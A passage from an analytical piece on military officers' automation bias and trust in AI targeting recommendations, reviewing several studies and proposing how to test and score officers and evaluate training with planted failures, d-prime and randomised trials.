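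One result counts against the idea that AI education made the difference. Cadets scored higher than the public on an index of AI knowledge, familiarity and experience (0.41 against 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1), but participants with higher scores were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice. The study's 870 rounds might have been too few to reveal a small effect.

The task was also much simpler than supervising a weapon. Participants compared silhouettes with a guide, and nobody would die if they were wrong. They could change an answer only after receiving advice, so the experiment could not test errors of omission. Operators of autonomous weapons constantly risk such errors, for example by missing a threat because no alert sounded.

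### The risk of knowing a little

The 702 members of the public came from an earlier experiment with 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, expected people with a little knowledge of AI to trust it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to recognise its limits. The results matched this expectation, with an estimated chance of switching after AI advice of 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most.

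People were also three or four percentage points more likely to switch their answers in harder rounds, and about two points more likely when the AI was described as well tested. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who had identified none.

These are not error rates, because people could also switch to a right answer. The high-knowledge end of the curve depends on few people, since only 25 of about 9,000 answered both questions about AI correctly. Horowitz and Kahn also compared different people at one time, so they could not see how anyone's trust changed with learning. Still, the curve suggests that a short course, such as an afternoon of slides, could move an officer from the wary end to the trusting middle. A force that never tested its officers would count that course as a success.

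### Soldiers who preferred their own eyes

An Israeli study found a tendency to trust AI too little. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), researchers built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer who worked on the study, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

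Preferring a human source is a mistake only if the software is at least as accurate, and a difference in approval rates cannot show whether it is. The same problem affects the finding about detailed information. The researchers write in their abstract, which the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, that explanations encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's advice. But soldiers who approve more strikes after reading an explanation have improved only if those strikes are right, so an examiner needs cases with known answers.

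In an Australian experiment reported in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers filmed scenes in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The trainees controlled a simulated gun and could open fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions.

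In one set of clips, trainees made many more mistakes when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle. Correct labels might have prevented some of those mistakes if the trainees had used them. The researchers had warned them beforehand that labels could be wrong, and suggest that this may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect. Even so, a course that dwells on the machine's failures might teach officers to disregard it.

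### What officers say they trust

Asking officers how far they trust a weapon is cheaper than testing the officers. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, now at the US Army War College, surveyed nearly 100 officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. Each rated nine imaginary AI systems whose precision, autonomy, effects and regulation varied at random.

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that officers' average trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust was lowest, at 0.47, for systems that would kill the most civilians. Officers also trusted systems more if international rules governed them.

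The following month Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at American universities. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that the cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept inaccurate systems, particularly ones that contributed most to the mission. The sample of senior officers was not representative of the American military, so the difference between the generations is uncertain.

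These surveys can help instructors anticipate attitudes in a classroom, but they cannot replace a test of behaviour. In the West Point experiment, cadets and the public had almost the same average score for trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often. Low trust does not guarantee refusal either. The full title of an earlier article, Lushenko (2023), which begins *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, adds that officers may not trust what they approve. One war-college officer wanted "precision above 95 percent" from strike systems with no accountable human. That demand is sensible, but it doesn't show whether the officer would notice if precision fell to 80 percent.

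### Scoring two officers

Suppose two officers each judge 100 recommendations, 80 of them right and 20 wrong. The figures in this and the following examples are invented.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 76 of 80 | 64 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 10 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Correct decisions overall | 86% | 81% |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 5% | 20% |
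| Share of wrong recommendations accepted | 50% | 15% |

Officer A has the higher overall accuracy but accepts half of the wrong recommendations. An officer who accepted every recommendation without looking would still score 80%. If examiners reported only the overall score, B's caution would look almost worthless.

Which officer is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *w* be the harm from accepting a wrong recommendation and *m* the harm from rejecting a right one. Officer A causes 10*w* + 4*m* and officer B causes 3*w* + 16*m*, so B does less harm if 7*w* is greater than 12*m*, which means a wrong acceptance is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a wrong rejection. This is clearly true for a drone hunting lorries near a village, because killing a farmer is far worse than letting a lorry escape until the next day. For a ship under missile attack, A may be the better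 choice, because rejecting a right recommendation could sink the ship, while accepting a wrong one often just wastes an interceptor, although the Patriot crews killed airmen by accepting wrong ones.

The balance also depends on how often the machine is wrong. If only 20 recommendations in 1,000 were wrong and both officers kept the same habits, A would accept ten wrong ones and reject 49 right ones, while B would accept three and reject 196. B would do less harm only if accepting a wrong recommendation was more than 21 times as bad as rejecting a right one. An examiner who plants many errors to save time must therefore recalculate the result for the error rate in the field. Even the recalculated result may overstate how well both officers would perform, since people tend to check less carefully when a machine is nearly always right.

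Many people will object to any figure for how many lorries a farmer's life is worth. A force can avoid choosing one by setting a maximum share of wrong recommendations that an officer may accept, then ranking the officers who stay within it by how many right ones they accept. With a maximum of 20%, B would pass and A would fail.

Instructors also need to know whether an officer is too willing to accept recommendations or can't tell right ones from wrong ones. Psychologists measure the ability to tell them apart with *d′* ("d-prime"). They convert each acceptance rate into its distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations, and subtract the figure for wrong recommendations from the figure for right ones. A scores 1.64 − 0 = 1.64 and B scores 0.84 − (−1.04) = 1.88, so their ability is about equal, and A mainly needs to demand more evidence before accepting. An officer who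 accepted right and wrong recommendations about equally often would score near zero and would need to learn more about the targets and the weapon, because greater caution would only make that officer reject more of both.

Twenty wrong recommendations are too few to measure an officer's acceptance rate precisely. B accepted three, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 38%. To show with 95% confidence that an officer accepts fewer than 15% of wrong recommendations, examiners would need the officer to reject 19 out of 19. The calculation is the same as for a weapon's clean trials (0.85¹⁹ ≈ 4.6%).

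### A programme of tests

A course certificate shows how an officer handled one version of a weapon while alert and in conditions the instructors chose. A force needs to retest the officer when these circumstances change.

*Planted failures* should come without notice. Airports test screeners in a similar way, by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real luggage. With a weapon, examiners must do this only in simulators and exercises without warheads. They should tell officers that the machine can be wrong, but not when it will be. Some planted failures should trigger no alert, such as a frozen camera, to test for the errors of omission that the West Point experiment left out. Some sessions should have no failures, so that examiners can also see who raises false alarms.

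Tests in *unfamiliar conditions* show whether officers rely on a recogniser less when it is less accurate. If a recogniser is right 95% of the time on dry farmland and 70% of the time in snow, an officer who accepts 90% of its recommendations in both has not adjusted to the snow. The examiners should also include a change that doesn't affect the recogniser, such as a new colour of paint, because an officer who stops every mission when anything looks different has not learned the weapon's limits either.

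Most of this research leaves out fatigue. Lushenko acknowledges that the war-college survey did not reproduce the lack of sleep and the anxiety of a crisis. Examiners could test each officer once when rested and once at the end of a night shift, with half the class taking the tired test first so that practice does not distort the comparison. They should record how long each decision takes as well as whether it is correct. In the earlier veto example, the operator had three seconds to spare, so a tired operator who took four seconds longer would be too late even with the right answer. If most of the class fails when tired, the remedy is shorter shifts, because more lessons will not prevent fatigue.

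After a software update, operators should take a new test before they supervise the changed weapon in its autonomous mode. The test should concentrate on cases that the old and new versions handle differently. An operator who caught 17 of 20 errors under the old version and 11 under the new one may still be expecting the old version's behavior, or may have had a bad day. If 30 operators take the test and nearly all of them do worse, the update or its instructions are probably at fault, and the force should withdraw the new version instead of blaming the operators.

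Operators can lose manual skill without anyone noticing as long as the machine works. Every few months, examiners should switch off the recogniser, have operators identify vehicles from raw video, and compare the results with each operator's score at certification. They should also test a comparison group that still identifies vehicles without a recogniser. If both groups get worse, the likely cause is ordinary forgetting or a harder test. If only the weapon's operators get worse, they have probably had too little practice because the machine does the identifying for them.

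Dobos and colleagues discuss a related fear, "moral deskilling", in which soldiers who leave ethical decisions to machines lose the ability to make them. Their experiment did not measure this because each trainee took part only briefly. Examiners could test for it by asking operators to make the same kind of decision unaided every year, such as whether a person near a target is trying to surrender. The operators would then explain their answers to assessors who do not know how long each has worked with the weapon.

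Instructors should not set or mark these tests, since they would be judging their own teaching and might drill their students on the answers. An operator who fails should stop supervising the weapon until they pass, with no further penalty. If failing could end a career, units would find ways to learn the planted cases in advance.

### Separating the course from selection

High scores at the end of a course do not show that it worked, because the students may have been good already or may have improved from having taken the test before. The best way to find out is to choose at random who takes the course first. Half of a group of officers would take it now and the other half in six months, and both halves would take the same tests before and after the first course. Random selection should roughly balance talent, ambition and experience with AI between the two halves.

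Suppose both halves accept 40% of wrong recommendations at the start. After the course, the trained half accepts 20% and the waiting half 32%. The waiting officers have improved by eight points without any teaching, perhaps because they remember the test, so the course accounts for only 12 points of the trained half's 20-point improvement. If individual scores typically vary by about 18 points around the average, testing about 35 officers in each half, or about five classes of 16 in total, would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a 12-point difference.

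The researchers would also have to check that the trained officers had not just become more suspicious. If the officers also accepted fewer right recommendations, and their *d′* had not risen, the course would have made them more cautious but no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. A short lecture might achieve the same for less money, which the researchers could test by first giving the waiting half that lecture. A further test six months later, on a different weapon, would show whether the officers had learned a general skill or only how to do well on one simulator. The waiting half could not take the course until after that test.

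West Point will not admit cadets by lottery, but researchers could test cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate, and test applicants who narrowly missed a place and went to other universities at the same times. If the two groups began with similar scores and the cadets improved more, selection could not easily explain the difference. Four years of military life still might, so the academy would need to vary the teaching about AI between classes at random to find out whether it helped.

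Records from the field are harder to interpret. Wrongful attacks should be too rare for a force to compare trained and untrained units within a few years. Counts of reported faults and near misses can be misleading, because a good course teaches officers to report faults that harmed nobody, so reports may rise at first even as mistakes fall. The force would need someone to review a random sample of recorded missions from both kinds of unit, including missions where nobody reported a problem.
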